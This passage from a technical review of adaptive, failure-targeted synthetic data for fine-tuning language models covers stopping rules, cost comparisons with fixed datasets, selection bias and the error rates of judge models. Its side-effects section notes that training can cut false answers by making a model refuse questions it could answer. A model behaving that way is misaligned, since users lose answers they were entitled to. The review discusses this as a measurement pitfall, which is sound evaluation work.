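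The second result is less conclusive than the first. Different models fail on different prompts, so a search tuned to the current model may do badly against the original even if it works well. Running the first-round prompts on the current model helps show whether training worked. If the model still fails on most of them, training has achieved little. If it passes nearly all of them, it has at least improved on the failures that the search found first, and a different search method can look for others.

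Wallace and colleagues' study of human adversaries used a frozen model as a similar control. Writers kept fooling the frozen model at a steady rate, so they probably had not run out of ideas when the retrained model became harder to fool.

### Ending training

*Early stopping* ends training when the model's failure rate on held-out prompts stops falling. After each round, developers save a copy of the model and test it on these prompts, which are never used for training. If several rounds pass without a new low, they stop and return to the copy with the lowest failure rate.

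A low failure rate is not enough on its own, because a model that has forgotten how to write code also names few invented packages. The rule therefore needs a second measurement of abilities that training should leave alone. Let Fₜ be the failure rate after round t, Gₜ the score on general tests and d the largest acceptable loss. The developer then chooses the round with

the lowest Fₜ for which Gₜ ≥ G₀ − d,

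where G₀ is the original model's score.

The choice of d can determine which method a developer selects. With a limit of two points, a developer would have had to reject Adaptive Unlearning on the larger model, where it lowered scores on the coding tests by 4.2 points. The best remaining choice would have been gradient ascent, although it left the rate of invented packages more than twice as high as Adaptive Unlearning did.

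The limit should be larger than the noise in the tests. HumanEval has 164 problems, so failing two more of them lowers the score by 1.2 points. The tests also need to cover abilities further from the training data, such as following general instructions for a coding model.

Early stopping can also preserve general ability by leaving the failures uncorrected, as it mostly did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with new facts. Developers therefore need to check how many of the targeted failures the chosen copy of the model has stopped making.

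#### Time limits

Spracklen and colleagues planned ten outer rounds for Adaptive Unlearning but limited runs to 24 hours for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. When a run reached the limit, they reported the checkpoint with the best results. The larger model's result came from restarting a similar run for another 12 hours. The paper describes no separate validation prompts for choosing the checkpoint, so the reported rates may be somewhat too favourable.

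A time limit also makes the result depend on the hardware, since a faster computer completes more rounds in 12 hours. More rounds are not necessarily better. The smaller model's rate of invented packages fell sharply early in training and then levelled off, so a patience rule might have ended the run sooner with nearly the same result. In a separate experiment, allowing ten rewordings per prompt instead of six led to a higher rate of invented packages.

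#### Target scores

Some developers may prefer to train until the failure rate drops below a fixed target, such as 5%. In that case, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate should be below the target, not just the measured rate. The number of times they check the rate also matters, for the same reason as when testing a single prompt.

The checker's errors can also make a target meaningless. Suppose that a judge model wrongly flags 5% of good answers and misses 20% of bad ones. If the true failure rate is f, the measured rate is

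0.05(1 − f) + 0.8f = 0.05 + 0.75f.

When the true failure rate is 5%, the judge measures 8.75%, and it would measure 5% only if the model never failed. If training stopped only when the measured rate fell below 5%, it would continue after the model had met the target. With a judge that raises no false alarms but misses 40% of bad answers, training would stop too early, because the measured rate is 5% when the true rate is about 8.3%.

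*Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a test for whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a limit when the judge is imperfect. The test adjusts the cut-off for the measured rate to account for the judge's errors. This requires knowing how often the judge errs, which can change in an adaptive loop as training alters the model's answers, so developers would need to check a sample of the judge's labels periodically.

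#### Stable answers and comparisons between rules

*Active learning*, in which a program chooses the examples that people label next, offers another criterion. The developer keeps a fixed pool of unlabelled examples and stops when successive versions of the model give nearly the same answers to them. This needs no checker, so it is easy to apply to a large pool of prompts. However, a model's answers can be stable and still wrong, so in a failure loop the criterion could show that training no longer changes the model much, but not that the failures are gone.

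The main studies of adaptive loops provide little evidence about which stopping rule works best. Spracklen and colleagues varied the number of training passes and rewordings but kept the same rule for retiring prompts, and Yuan and Qian used the same patience on every benchmark. Neither study can show whether a different rule would have produced a better model, or an equally good one at lower cost.

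Comparing rules for ending training would take fairly little compute, because a single run could test them all. A developer could run one loop well past the point where it seems finished, save the model after every round, and work out afterwards when each rule would have ended training. Rules for retiring prompts or adding data need separate runs, because they change what the model trains on next.

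## Does adaptive generation beat a fixed dataset of the same cost?

With the same number of training examples, adaptive generation often beats a fixed dataset, usually by a modest margin. The advantage can disappear when the comparison includes the cost of finding the failures. The result also depends heavily on how adaptive generation selects examples, because training mainly on failures can make a model worse at ordinary questions.

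### What to hold equal

Developers can compare the two approaches on three different measures of cost:

| Held equal | What this leaves out |
|---|---|
| Number of training examples | All the work of searching, checking and discarding |
| Teacher tokens (text that the teacher reads or writes) | Work by the target model, such as answering seed questions and retraining |
| Total compute | Human labour, and price differences between models |

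An adaptive loop that reaches the same accuracy as a fixed dataset with half as many examples is more efficient per training example. If it needed ten teacher calls for every example it kept, though, it is probably less efficient once those calls are counted.

The fixed dataset should also come from the same teacher, with the same filters and training settings. Otherwise, gains from a better teacher or a stricter filter can be mistaken for a benefit of adaptivity. The simplest control is the same loop with randomly chosen seeds.

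### Choosing seeds with the target model's help

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, ran this control. They write that no earlier work had compared such loops with static generation of questions and answers. Each round of their loop has four steps:

1. The target model answers every question in a pool of seeds.
2. A selection method scores the questions and picks 1,000.
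3. The teacher writes a new question based on each one and answers it.
4. The new pairs join those from all earlier rounds, and a fresh copy of the target model trains on the whole collection.

In the control, step 2 picks the 1,000 seeds at random. Random selection doesn't depend on the target model, so the control amounts to static generation of the same size. Neither version gives the teacher the target model's mistakes, so the experiment tests only the choice of seeds.

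The researchers used four pairs of model and task, with three runs each. These are the results for the selection method that did best overall:

| Task | Target model | Seeds | Generated examples | Target's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Mistral-7B | 7,473 | 10,000 | 80.6% | 94.9% |
| Math1-3 (easier competition problems) | Llama-3-8B | 3,504 | 10,000 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
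| ProntoQA (logic) | Qwen1.5-7B | 2,880 | 8,000 | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| Game of 24 | Qwen2.5-7B | 2,217 | 6,000 | 85.0% | 22.6% |

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The target model became far better at the game than its teacher because the teacher built new puzzles backwards from known solutions and a program checked the arithmetic.

Random selection needed between 1.3 and 2 times as many examples to match the best adaptive method on each task.

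#### Which selection method works best

The best method overall was the loss of the target model on its own answer. If ŷ is the answer the model writes to question x, the score is

−(1/|ŷ|) Σ log p(ŷⱼ | x, ŷ₍<j₎),

where |ŷ| is the number of tokens in the answer and ŷⱼ is the token at position j. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.11, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.6 scores about 0.51. The loop picks the questions with the highest scores, where the model was least sure of what it wrote. It needs neither a correct answer nor a second model.

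More elaborate methods did no better:

- **Judging by a large model.** The teacher answers each seed question itself, then scores its own answer and the target model's. This beat random selection, but by less than the loss did and at a much higher cost.
- **Reward scores.** A separate eight-billion-parameter model rates the target's answers, and the loop picks the questions with the lowest ratings. This was slightly better than the loss on ProntoQA but worse than random selection on the Game of 24. The reward model favoured long answers, whatever their quality.
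- **Diversity.** BADGE looks for questions that are both uncertain and different from one another, and Lion takes equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Neither did much better than random selection.

Kessler and colleagues also tried the most literal form of failure-guided generation, picking seeds that the target model answered wrongly. This did as well as selecting seeds by loss on Math1-3 and the Game of 24, and at least as well on ProntoQA, but on GSM8K it did much worse than random selection. Whether the model answered correctly can therefore be a worse basis for choosing seeds than a graded measure of its uncertainty.

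The overall ranking is based on counts of wins, and the standard for a win was low. One method beat another at a given dataset size if the ranges within one standard error of their mean accuracies did not overlap. With three runs per method and ordinary random noise, one of two equally good methods would beat the other by this standard in roughly a quarter of comparisons. The counts are also not independent, since each dataset contains the ones before it. The saving over random selection appeared on all four tasks and is better supported than the ranking behind the loss.

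#### Why the choice of seeds matters

A hard seed often doesn't produce a hard new question. For GSM8K, the teacher changes the names, objects and quantities and adds one to three operations, which can remove whatever made the original difficult. The loss on a single seed therefore correlated only weakly with the loss on the question generated from it, but the median loss of a whole batch of seeds correlated strongly with the median loss of the questions generated from them. Random changes to individual questions largely cancel out over 1,000 questions, so seed selection shifts the difficulty of the batch even though it can't control the difficulty of any one question.

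This also explains why the loop has to take only the highest-scoring seeds. When the researchers drew GSM8K seeds with probabilities based on their scores, instead of taking the top 1,000, the result looked almost the same as a random sample and the benefit disappeared. Picking the seeds with the lowest loss did worse than picking those with the highest.

#### The same experiment under three measures

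Selection by loss beats a fixed dataset whether the two are matched on number of examples or on teacher tokens, because the teacher only writes examples. Selection by a judge does badly on teacher tokens. The teacher has to make at least 7,473 calls per round to judge all 7,473 GSM8K seeds, whereas writing and answering 1,000 new questions takes about 2,000 calls.

Training on a fixed dataset takes less compute. The adaptive loop trains a fresh model on 1,000 examples, another on 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000. A fixed dataset needs one training run, on at most 20,000 examples, to reach the same accuracy. Kessler and colleagues assume that the teacher's compute outweighs all of the target model's. That is reasonable when the teacher is up to a thousand times larger, but less so when the teacher is small or the target model writes its own training data.

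### When data from failures does not help

The strongest evidence against training on failures comes from people who wrote questions to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned paid writers to two kinds of work. Some wrote ordinary questions about short Wikipedia passages, while others earned a bonus for every question that a model answered wrongly. The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions from the same passages: ordinary questions, questions that had fooled the model BERT, and a random selection from the writers who were trying to fool it. This table gives the share of exactly correct answers after training RoBERTa on each set:

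| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (numerical reasoning) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but usually worsened them on other datasets. DROP was an exception, but its question writers had also tried to fool a model. BERT itself did significantly better on nine of twelve outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, by more than ten points on six.

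Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT worsened results on most tests. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided them. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 adversarial questions and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Training only on the last group therefore provides few examples of a very common kind of question. Adding the original training data reduced the harm, and adversarial questions then worked about as well as ordinary ones on more of the datasets.

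Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round. In the twenty-round study by Wallace and colleagues, the better method depended on the budget. Training on ordinary data worked better early on, but by the end the model trained on adversarial data, written against a regularly updated model, made 26% fewer errors. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much because it took longer to write and verify. The researchers still considered the adversarial data better value because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off.

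However, the gain was narrow. All the training data and the test were about the same ten passages. On two outside tests, the models did about equally well whichever data they had trained on.

### Difficulty and coverage in newer models

More recent experiments test whether language models learn more from hard examples than from random ones. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) compared five measures of difficulty with random selection as ways to choose training data. They tested Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, selecting between 1% and 75% of the training data. Random selection was always competitive and often the best.

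Their explanation is *coverage*, meaning how well the selected examples represent the full dataset. They measured this by grouping similar training questions into clusters and comparing each cluster's share of the selected examples with its share of the whole. Larger mismatches went with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They then selected one example from each of many clusters, regardless of difficulty. This matched or beat random selection on the three question sets, and it beat every other method at small sizes on Tülu 3, a much more varied training mixture.

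This fits the weak results of the diversity methods that Kessler and colleagues tried, since a random sample from a single kind of task already covers that task well, but it is harder to reconcile with the good results of selection by loss. Pandia and colleagues trained directly on the difficult examples and chose them only once, whereas in the adaptive loop the teacher's rewriting adds variety and the selection changes as the target model improves. Both of these features of the loop may protect coverage, though neither study tested this.

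*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested data selection in a loop where the model generates its own training data. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a judge picked the better answer in some of the pairs, and the model trained on those preferences with DPO. Selecting uncertain prompts and pairs with a large difference in implied quality gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did prevent some collapses in the weakest model, Gemma-2B, which in one setting lost an average of 9.6 points on general tests with random pairs and none with selected pairs. Both versions used fresh answers from the current model, so the result is evidence against elaborate selection, not against regenerating data as the model changes.

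Other results depend on how hard the examples are for the particular model:

- *Too hard to learn from.* *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. Leaving out the two hardest levels raised accuracy on those same levels, from 24.9% to 29.0% on level 4 and from 12.5% to 14.9% on level 5. A random subset of the same size did worse than the full dataset, so the smaller size does not explain the gain.
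- *Hard but learnable.* *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found the opposite with Qwen3-4B, also trained with GRPO. On a competition test, training on the hardest examples gave 40.0% accuracy and training on random ones 33.3%. The test has 15 questions, so the difference is a single question, though harder examples also helped on the easier test that matched the training data.
- *Already common.* In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a translation system's accuracy on specified terms rose from 78.7% with only easy training examples to 89.9% with only hard ones, at equal size. Compared with a random sample, the gain from hard examples was just 1.3 points, because the source text was already full of hard sentences.

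Targeting synthetic data at a model's failures may not help even when those failures are known exactly. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) reports a computer vision experiment, planned in advance, on detecting camouflaged objects. Allocating synthetic images according to the model's uncertainty improved the score by 0.0024 over random allocation, which is below the noise threshold of 0.0069. Allocating them by the model's true errors did not help either. However, the added images replaced some original ones during training, and the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

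### Diagnosing the missing skill

A question can be hard for reasons unrelated to its topic. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that had to find an unknown constant in the equation of an ellipse. It handled the geometry but failed to solve the equation at the end. A search for similar training questions returns more questions about ellipses, but the model needs practice with equations such as 1/√(x + 4) = 2.

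STAT has a teacher model read the target model's poor answers and list the skills the target model failed to apply. STAT-Sel gives more weight to existing training questions that need those skills, and STAT-Syn has the teacher write new ones. The main comparisons all used 9,500 training examples based on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The average covers MATH and eight other mathematics scores.

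| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B: MATH | Llama-3.2-3B: average | Qwen2.5-3B: MATH | Qwen2.5-3B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 30.5 | 55.8 | 39.4 |
| All questions | 45.2 | 31.7 | 56.6 | 39.9 |
| Hardest questions | 45.6 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 40.1 |
| Questions similar to failures | 46.0 | 32.8 | 57.5 | 41.6 |
| New questions similar to failures | 48.8 | 33.0 | 56.4 | 41.6 |
| STAT-Sel | 51.5 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 |
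| STAT-Syn | 50.2 | 37.2 | 59.4 | 44.6 |

The similarity-based controls are the most useful because they start from the same failures as STAT and leave out only the diagnosis. They did worse than STAT on both models. The models most often lacked basic skills such as rearranging equations, which may be why training on the hardest questions helped so little.

The comparison is less equal on cost, because diagnosis requires a reward model and extra teacher calls that the count of 9,500 examples does not include. He and colleagues also took the 1,000 diagnosis questions from the MATH test set. They did not score the models on these questions, but the methods in the two rows without any targeting could not use them. A further control, with new questions about randomly chosen skills, would have separated the benefit of targeting from the benefit of new questions in general.

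In the simplest setting of *DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), a teacher model receives a list of the target model's errors and writes new training examples over several rounds. In the control, the teacher receives random training examples instead of the errors.

| Task | Target model | Before training | Teacher sees random examples | Teacher sees errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
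| GQA (questions about images) | PaliGemma 3B | 44.18 | 43.48 | 47.90 |
| MATH | Gemma2 2B | 15.78 | 19.78 | 23.44 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Llama3 8B | 16.50 | 16.50 | 18.91 |

Seeing the errors added 3.5 points on average. The advantage shrank to about 2 points when the errors were sorted by skill, and to about 1 point when the system also planned the data as a tree of skills and subskills. On GQA, the tree alone produced nearly all of the gain, scoring 49.53 without information about errors and 49.76 with it. Coverage probably explains this too, since the tree spreads the data evenly over many subskills. In Yuan and Qian's Forge too, examples written from randomly chosen training items slightly lowered the average score, while the full method raised it.

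Teacher quality mattered more than information about errors. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o as the teacher in the simplest setting, the average gain fell from 4.6 points to 0.8, and the gain on MATH disappeared. The trained models improved most on skills of medium difficulty, which is consistent with the finding that small models can learn little from very hard problems.

### When the search pays for itself

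Suppose that an adaptive loop needs n examples and a fixed dataset needs r times as many for the same accuracy. Let g be the cost of generating and checking an example, t the cost of training on it, and S everything extra that the loop spends on scoring seeds and retraining. The loop is cheaper if

S < (r − 1) · n · (g + t).

For a loop like the one on GSM8K, suppose n = 10,000 and r = 1.5. The loop saves 5,000 examples, but the target model has to answer 7,473 seed questions in each of ten rounds, and the nine earlier training runs process another 45,000 examples. Subtracting the 5,000 saved examples, which the loop doesn't have to train on, leaves 40,000 extra. The loop is therefore cheaper if generating one example costs more than about 15 answers from the target model plus 8 times the cost of training on an example. If r is 2, the threshold falls to about 7 answers plus 3.5 times the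 training cost. The loop makes more sense when teacher data is expensive, while a developer with a cheap teacher may do better to generate more data and train once.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, reached a similar conclusion about selecting from existing data. Once they counted the compute used for selection, many powerful methods were almost never the best use of compute. Selection by perplexity became worthwhile only when the model being trained was about five times larger than the model doing the selecting, and selection by gradients only when it was ten times larger. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, recommends simple rules or random sampling unless the compute used for selection is spread over enough later training. A failure loop can't easily use a smaller model for the search, since different models fail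 on different prompts, so it has to save compute mainly by generating fewer examples.

A checker that uses little compute reduces S directly. Computing the loss on the model's own answers takes little compute beyond generating them, and a registry lookup takes almost none.

r is higher when failures are concentrated in a small share of prompts. If 5% of ordinary prompts expose a weakness, a fixed set of 10,000 contains about 500 relevant examples, while a search that succeeds half the time would supply 5,000. If half of all prompts expose it, a random set already contains 5,000, and a search could at most double that. The translation system was close to the second case. ReverseGen's failure guidance raised the share of uncertain questions by less than a factor of two, and its benefit at equal size was correspondingly small. However, the more a loop concentrates its data, the more ordinary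 examples it needs to preserve coverage.

The target model can answer every example in a small seed pool quickly, but a small pool also leaves fewer examples to select from. LLM2LLM's large gains from 74 seeds were measured against training on the seeds alone, so they don't show whether adaptive generation beats a fixed dataset of the same cost. Ordinary data led early on in the study by Wallace and colleagues, so a developer with few examples of any kind should probably begin with broad coverage and start searching for failures once the gains from ordinary data level off.

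## How can one tell that failures have become rarer?

Developers need a separate test on prompts that the adaptive loop did not choose, with a checker whose error rate they have measured. The failure counts that the loop collects while it runs are unreliable because it selects prompts that cause failures, trains the model on them and drops those that no longer cause failures. These counts can fall even if ordinary users notice no difference.

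### Searched prompts and ordinary use

Suppose a model fails half the time on one kind of prompt, which makes up 1% of the prompts it receives, and fails on 0.5% of the rest. A search finds the first kind, and training cuts the failure rate on those prompts to 5%.

| Prompts | Share of use | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind found by the search | 1% | 50% | 5% |
| All others | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
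| Overall | 100% | 0.995% | 0.545% |

Failures on the searched prompts have fallen by 90%, but overall failures have fallen by only about 45%, because half of the original failures came from the other prompts, which training did not improve. If training also raised the failure rate on those other prompts by just half a percentage point, from 0.5% to 1%, the overall rate would be 1.04%, slightly higher than before.

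A model's failure rate can differ widely between ordinary prompts and prompts chosen to make it fail. On financial documents, Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 94% of the original questions faithfully, but only 72% after they searched for equivalent rewordings. Lee and colleagues warn that their edited prompts measure vulnerability under pressure, not how often a model hallucinates in real use.

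The searched rate is still useful for checking whether training repaired the weakness it targeted, and it matters more when an adversary can choose the prompts. For ordinary use, the most direct measurement is a random sample of real prompts, but the sample must be large if failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.995% to 0.545% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 5,900 prompts for each model, of which only about 59 would be the searched kind. Developers who know how common that kind is can test more of those prompts separately and weight the result by their share of real prompts, here 1%.

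### Selection effects

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts. Sampling once per prompt gives about 100 failures. If the loop keeps only those 100 prompts, their recorded failure rate is 100%, but the same model would fail on only about 10% of them if sampled again without further training. A developer who trained the model between the two measurements could wrongly credit the training with a 90% reduction in failures.

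Real prompts differ in difficulty, so selection does find some that are worse than average. If f is a prompt's failure rate and E is the average over all prompts, those kept after one failed sample have an average failure rate of

E[f²] / E[f].

If half of the prompts fail 2% of the time and half fail 20% of the time, the average failure rate is 11%. Among the prompts that failed when sampled once, the average is about 18%, which is the correct baseline if only those prompts are kept. Developers have to sample the original model again on the chosen prompts to measure this baseline.

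Searches that keep the best of several attempts, as Lee and colleagues' does, add to the problem. If each of five versions of a prompt produced a failure 20% of the time and editing had no effect, at least one answer would still fail in 67% of runs. The researchers repeated the search three times and got similar averages, but each repetition selected results in the same way. Collecting new answers to the saved prompts would separate effective edits from lucky samples.

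Spracklen and colleagues avoid the main selection effect in their study of invented packages because they measure the baseline on the 40 test prompts rather than on the samples used to choose the training prompts.

### How new are the test prompts?

A held-out prompt can still be very close to one used in training. For a model that has learned not to import quickplot in charting scripts, there are at least five levels of testing:

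| Test | Example | What a low failure rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New samples | The same charting request, answered again | The model has stopped failing on this prompt |
| New wordings of training seeds | The same chart, requested in other words | The correction does not depend on the wording |
| New seeds | A request for a web scraper | The correction carries over to other tasks |
| New domains | A request for JavaScript code | The correction carries over to other package registries |
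| Real traffic | A random sample of users' requests | Users encounter fewer failures |

The package study reaches only the second level, because its test set consists of two variants of each training prompt. The training loop also reworded the training prompts, so some test prompts may closely resemble ones used in training. A model could do well by learning which packages suit these 20 tasks, such as sending Slack messages or analysing genome sequences, and still invent packages for other tasks. The two variants of each training prompt also share a task, so the test set contains 20 pairs of related prompts rather than 40 independent ones.

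The seeds came from the researchers' much larger earlier benchmark, which could have supplied new tasks for a third-level test.

#### How the checkpoint was chosen

For runs that reached the time limit, Spracklen and colleagues reported the best checkpoint without naming a validation set. The main text says that the 40 test prompts were completely held out of training, but the appendix on released materials describes 40 prompts "used for training and evaluation". It is therefore unclear whether they used the test prompts to choose the checkpoint.

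If they did, the comparison would be uneven, because the results for gradient ascent and NPO come from their final checkpoints, while those for Adaptive Unlearning come from a selected one. This could explain part of the difference between the methods, but probably not all of it.

### Reusing a test set

Choosing the best candidate and reporting its score on the same data produces a bias called the *winner's curse*. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that equally good candidates get slightly different scores on a finite test, so the top score is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest measured rate will average about 3.5%. The bias is usually smaller when the checkpoints share a test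 set, because their errors tend to be in similar directions.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses the wider problem of reusing test data. A test set gives a valid estimate as long as the model does not depend on it. Developers make the model depend on it when they use the set to tune settings, check a stopping condition or pick the best of many models, even if the model never trains on the set. Standard corrections for multiple tests require a list of tests fixed in advance, but developers usually decide what to try next after seeing the last result.

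Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, limits how much developers learn about the test set. For each result they check, a program compares the training data with the test data. If the two agree closely, it only confirms this; otherwise, it returns a figure with random noise added. The number of checks it can support grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of times the developers overfit grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method that reveals even less, returning only yes or no.

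Thresholdout assumes that the training and holdout sets are random samples from the same source. An adaptive loop breaks this assumption because it searches for its training prompts, so the two sets would differ even without overfitting. A simpler approach is to use one validation set for every decision and a final test set only once. Developers also need new test prompts for the next version of the model, especially if they turn failures on the old ones into training seeds. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of answers about the news, replaces about 500 of its roughly 3,000 prompts every month to keep up with events, which also makes those prompts harder to tune for.

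### When the checker is wrong

Suppose that 2% of a model's outputs are wrong, and that a judge model catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the correct outputs. For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Accepted | 2 | 931 | 933 |

About 73% of the flagged outputs are correct, so a loop that trains the model to avoid them would mostly teach it to avoid correct answers. The problem grows as the model improves. When only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, about 92% of the flagged ones are correct.

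Searching for failures reduces the share of flagged outputs that are actually correct. If half of the outputs are wrong, only about 5% of those the judge flags as wrong are correct. This holds only if the judge is as accurate on prompts found by the search as on ordinary ones, which is doubtful because the search also favours prompts that confuse the judge.

Published figures for a judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right) also depend on the share of tested outputs that are wrong. Because supported claims are far more common than unsupported ones, Wilde and colleagues raised the share of unsupported claims to 20% when testing their factuality judge. This helps measure both kinds of error, but it overstates the judge's precision in ordinary use. The judge in the example would have a precision of 82% if 20% of outputs were wrong, compared with 27% if 2% were wrong.

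#### How reliable are current judges?

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) found a similar problem in practice in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from medical guidelines. They reviewed all 606 claims the checker refuted by hand, and a doctor confirmed the ones they labelled as hallucinations. Only 284, or 47%, were true hallucinations. Another 235 were errors by the checker, and the remaining 87 reflected differences between sources or guideline versions. The doctor's blind review of 100 accepted claims implied that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong.

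The system then rewrote the refuted claims and reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but the rewriting introduced 35% of those errors. A checker with many false alarms can therefore still be useful if the correction draws on reliable evidence, a safeguard that is missing from a loop that only suppresses flagged text.

Results elsewhere depend on the field and the judge:

- **Code.** *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) compares a judge with human labels for 138 responses. The judge found 93% of the hallucinations, and 89% of its flags were right.
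- **Answers from search engines.** In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini-3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that one annotator identified. However, half of the sample consisted of claims that Gemini had already flagged, which makes missed errors look rarer.
- **General knowledge.** According to *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini missed only 0.46% of wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It rejected 8.5% of the correct answers, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. Training on such labels could make a model overconfident.
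- **Mental health.** *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that GPT judges missed 90.7% of the hallucinations in chatbot answers.

The choice of judge can also determine which of two models looks better. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) gave five judges the same 400 answers from two fine-tuned dental hygiene coaches. The judges flagged from 3.5% to 39% of a model's answers as hallucinations. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged one model 17.5 percentage points more often than the other, while the remaining judges found gaps of 1 to 3.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol also flagged 39 answers that no other judge flagged. No expert had graded the answers, so it may have detected real errors that the others missed or raised more false alarms.

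Human labels are not always a reliable standard either. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 of a judge's apparent false alarms and found that none were actually false. In most cases, the judge had spotted a different error from the one the label covered. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that medical experts reviewed 124 disputed sections of chatbot answers and found errors in 78% of those that a judge had flagged but the original labels treated as correct.

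In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two of the paper's authors reviewed summaries on which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original label. They sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on another, but they could see the models' explanations, which may have influenced them. Reviewers who see neither the original label nor the models' verdicts would provide stronger evidence.

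#### Correcting the measured rate

When developers know a judge's error rates, they can estimate the true failure rate from the share of flagged outputs. Let m be that share, s the share of wrong outputs that the judge catches, and a the share of correct outputs that it flags. The estimate is

(m − a) / (s − a).

This is a form of the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply to judge models. In the example, it gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. When failures are rare, a small error in the judge's false-alarm rate can change the estimate substantially. If the judge really flagged 6% of correct outputs instead of 5%, the same measurement would imply a failure rate of only 0.8%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within one percentage point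 takes roughly 1,800 outputs that people have labelled correct.

Reviewing every flagged output by hand, plus a random sample of the accepted ones, is often more efficient. In the example, this means checking the 67 flagged outputs per 1,000 and using the sample to estimate how many errors the judge missed. Masimov and colleagues used this design.

The judge's error rates may also change when the model is trained. If the trained model writes in a style that lowers the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 4%, the share of flagged outputs drops from 6.7% to 5.7% even though the model makes as many errors as before. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A scoring program took the last answer option that a response mentioned, so it penalised models that stated their answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned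 model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points. Developers should therefore measure the checker's error rates separately on outputs from before and after training.

### Side effects

General tests can reveal lost ability. After factual training, they should include related facts that the model knew before.

A model can give fewer false answers just by refusing more questions, including ones it could answer correctly. Suppose a model originally answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 400 falsely. After training, it gives 450 correct answers, 100 false ones and 450 refusals. The share of questions with a false answer has fallen from 40% to 10%, but 18% of the answers it does give are still false, and it gives a quarter fewer correct answers. Reporting all three counts makes this visible. A test should also include solvable tasks alongside impossible ones, as *Refusing the Impossible*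 does, because a model that refuses everything would do well on the impossible tasks alone.

Errors can also move to a form that the checker does not cover. Some responses in *Refusing the Impossible* used a real package but invented part of its interface, such as the method Jose.JWS.sign in the package jose. Such code would pass a registry lookup. Standard coding tests such as HumanEval would probably miss the problem too, since most of their tasks are short functions that need no outside packages. Running the generated code with its packages installed would catch many of these errors.

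The failure rate can fall even when the number of failures does not. In the package study, a model that lists two invented packages among ten has a rate of 20%. If it adds ten real ones, the rate drops to 10%, but a user still sees two invented names. Invented names are most frequent in answers about which packages would be useful rather than required, but the main results combine both kinds of answers. Reporting the two separately, along with the number of invented names per answer, would make the result easier to interpret.

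#### What KL divergence measures

Developers can compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and original models without labelling any outputs as right or wrong. For possible outputs x, it is

KL(p_new ‖ p_old) = Σ p_new(x) · log(p_new(x) / p_old(x)).

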